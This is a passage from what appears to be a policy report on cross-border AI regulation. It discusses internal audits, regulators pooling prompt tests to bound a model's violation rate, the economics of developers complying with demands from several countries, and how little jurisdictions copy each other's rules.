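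An auditor inside the company could examine training, monitoring and safeguards that a foreign regulator cannot see. But the company hires the auditor, and the published deadlines include no duty to share the findings with other governments. The auditor will also be checking safety controls, which may have nothing to do with Brazilian or Canadian law. A foreign government could still ask for the audit report as a condition of market access. Once the report exists, the company could easily provide a copy, although it may worry about leaks and lawsuits.

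### Pooling tests and copying demands

Countries without inspection powers could share the work of testing models from outside. If ten regulators each sent 300 different prompts and found no violations, together they could put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.1%, instead of the 1% each could establish alone. They would have to test the same version of the model against the same rule. A common rule is realistic for help with bomb-making or sexual images of children, which nearly every country prohibits, but not for insults to a president, because each country would be protecting its own. Tests of the underlying model are easier to share than tests of a local filter, because a filter that works in Japanese may fail in Portuguese. Even where rules or filters differ, regulators could share methods for writing prompts and judging answers.

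Identical demands from several countries would also give the developer more reason to comply. In the earlier example, a developer left a small market worth 20 because the cheapest way to comply was a worldwide change costing 35. Two such markets are worth 40 together, so the developer does better to make the change if both countries are certain to block it for refusing and it has to pay for the change only once. If the chance of a block in each country were only one in ten, 18 such countries would have to make the same demand before complying was worthwhile.

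The texts that Schwab and colleagues collected show little sign of such coordination. Several governments belong to an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, but the survey covers written rules, so it cannot show how much the network's members share. A Chatham House study cited in the survey argues that meaningful global coordination is not possible while private companies hold the data on what models can do.

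Governments also haven't copied much of one another's wording. The Emirates, New South Wales, India and the EU each describe the risk of humans losing control of an AI system differently, and they share no common threshold. No other jurisdiction has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name, though South Korea also uses a measure of capability to decide which models its rules cover. Chile's government proposed a text close to the AI Act, but experts there told Schwab and colleagues that companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it, and the experts did not expect it to pass in that form.

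Regulators have copied each other more readily when they already had the powers they needed, as with the WhatsApp orders in Italy, Brazil and Turkey. Anyone could check whether those orders had worked by seeing whether the rival chatbots were back on WhatsApp. But to rely on another country's findings about a model's answers, a regulator would need to know which version that country tested, which prompts it used, and who judged the results.
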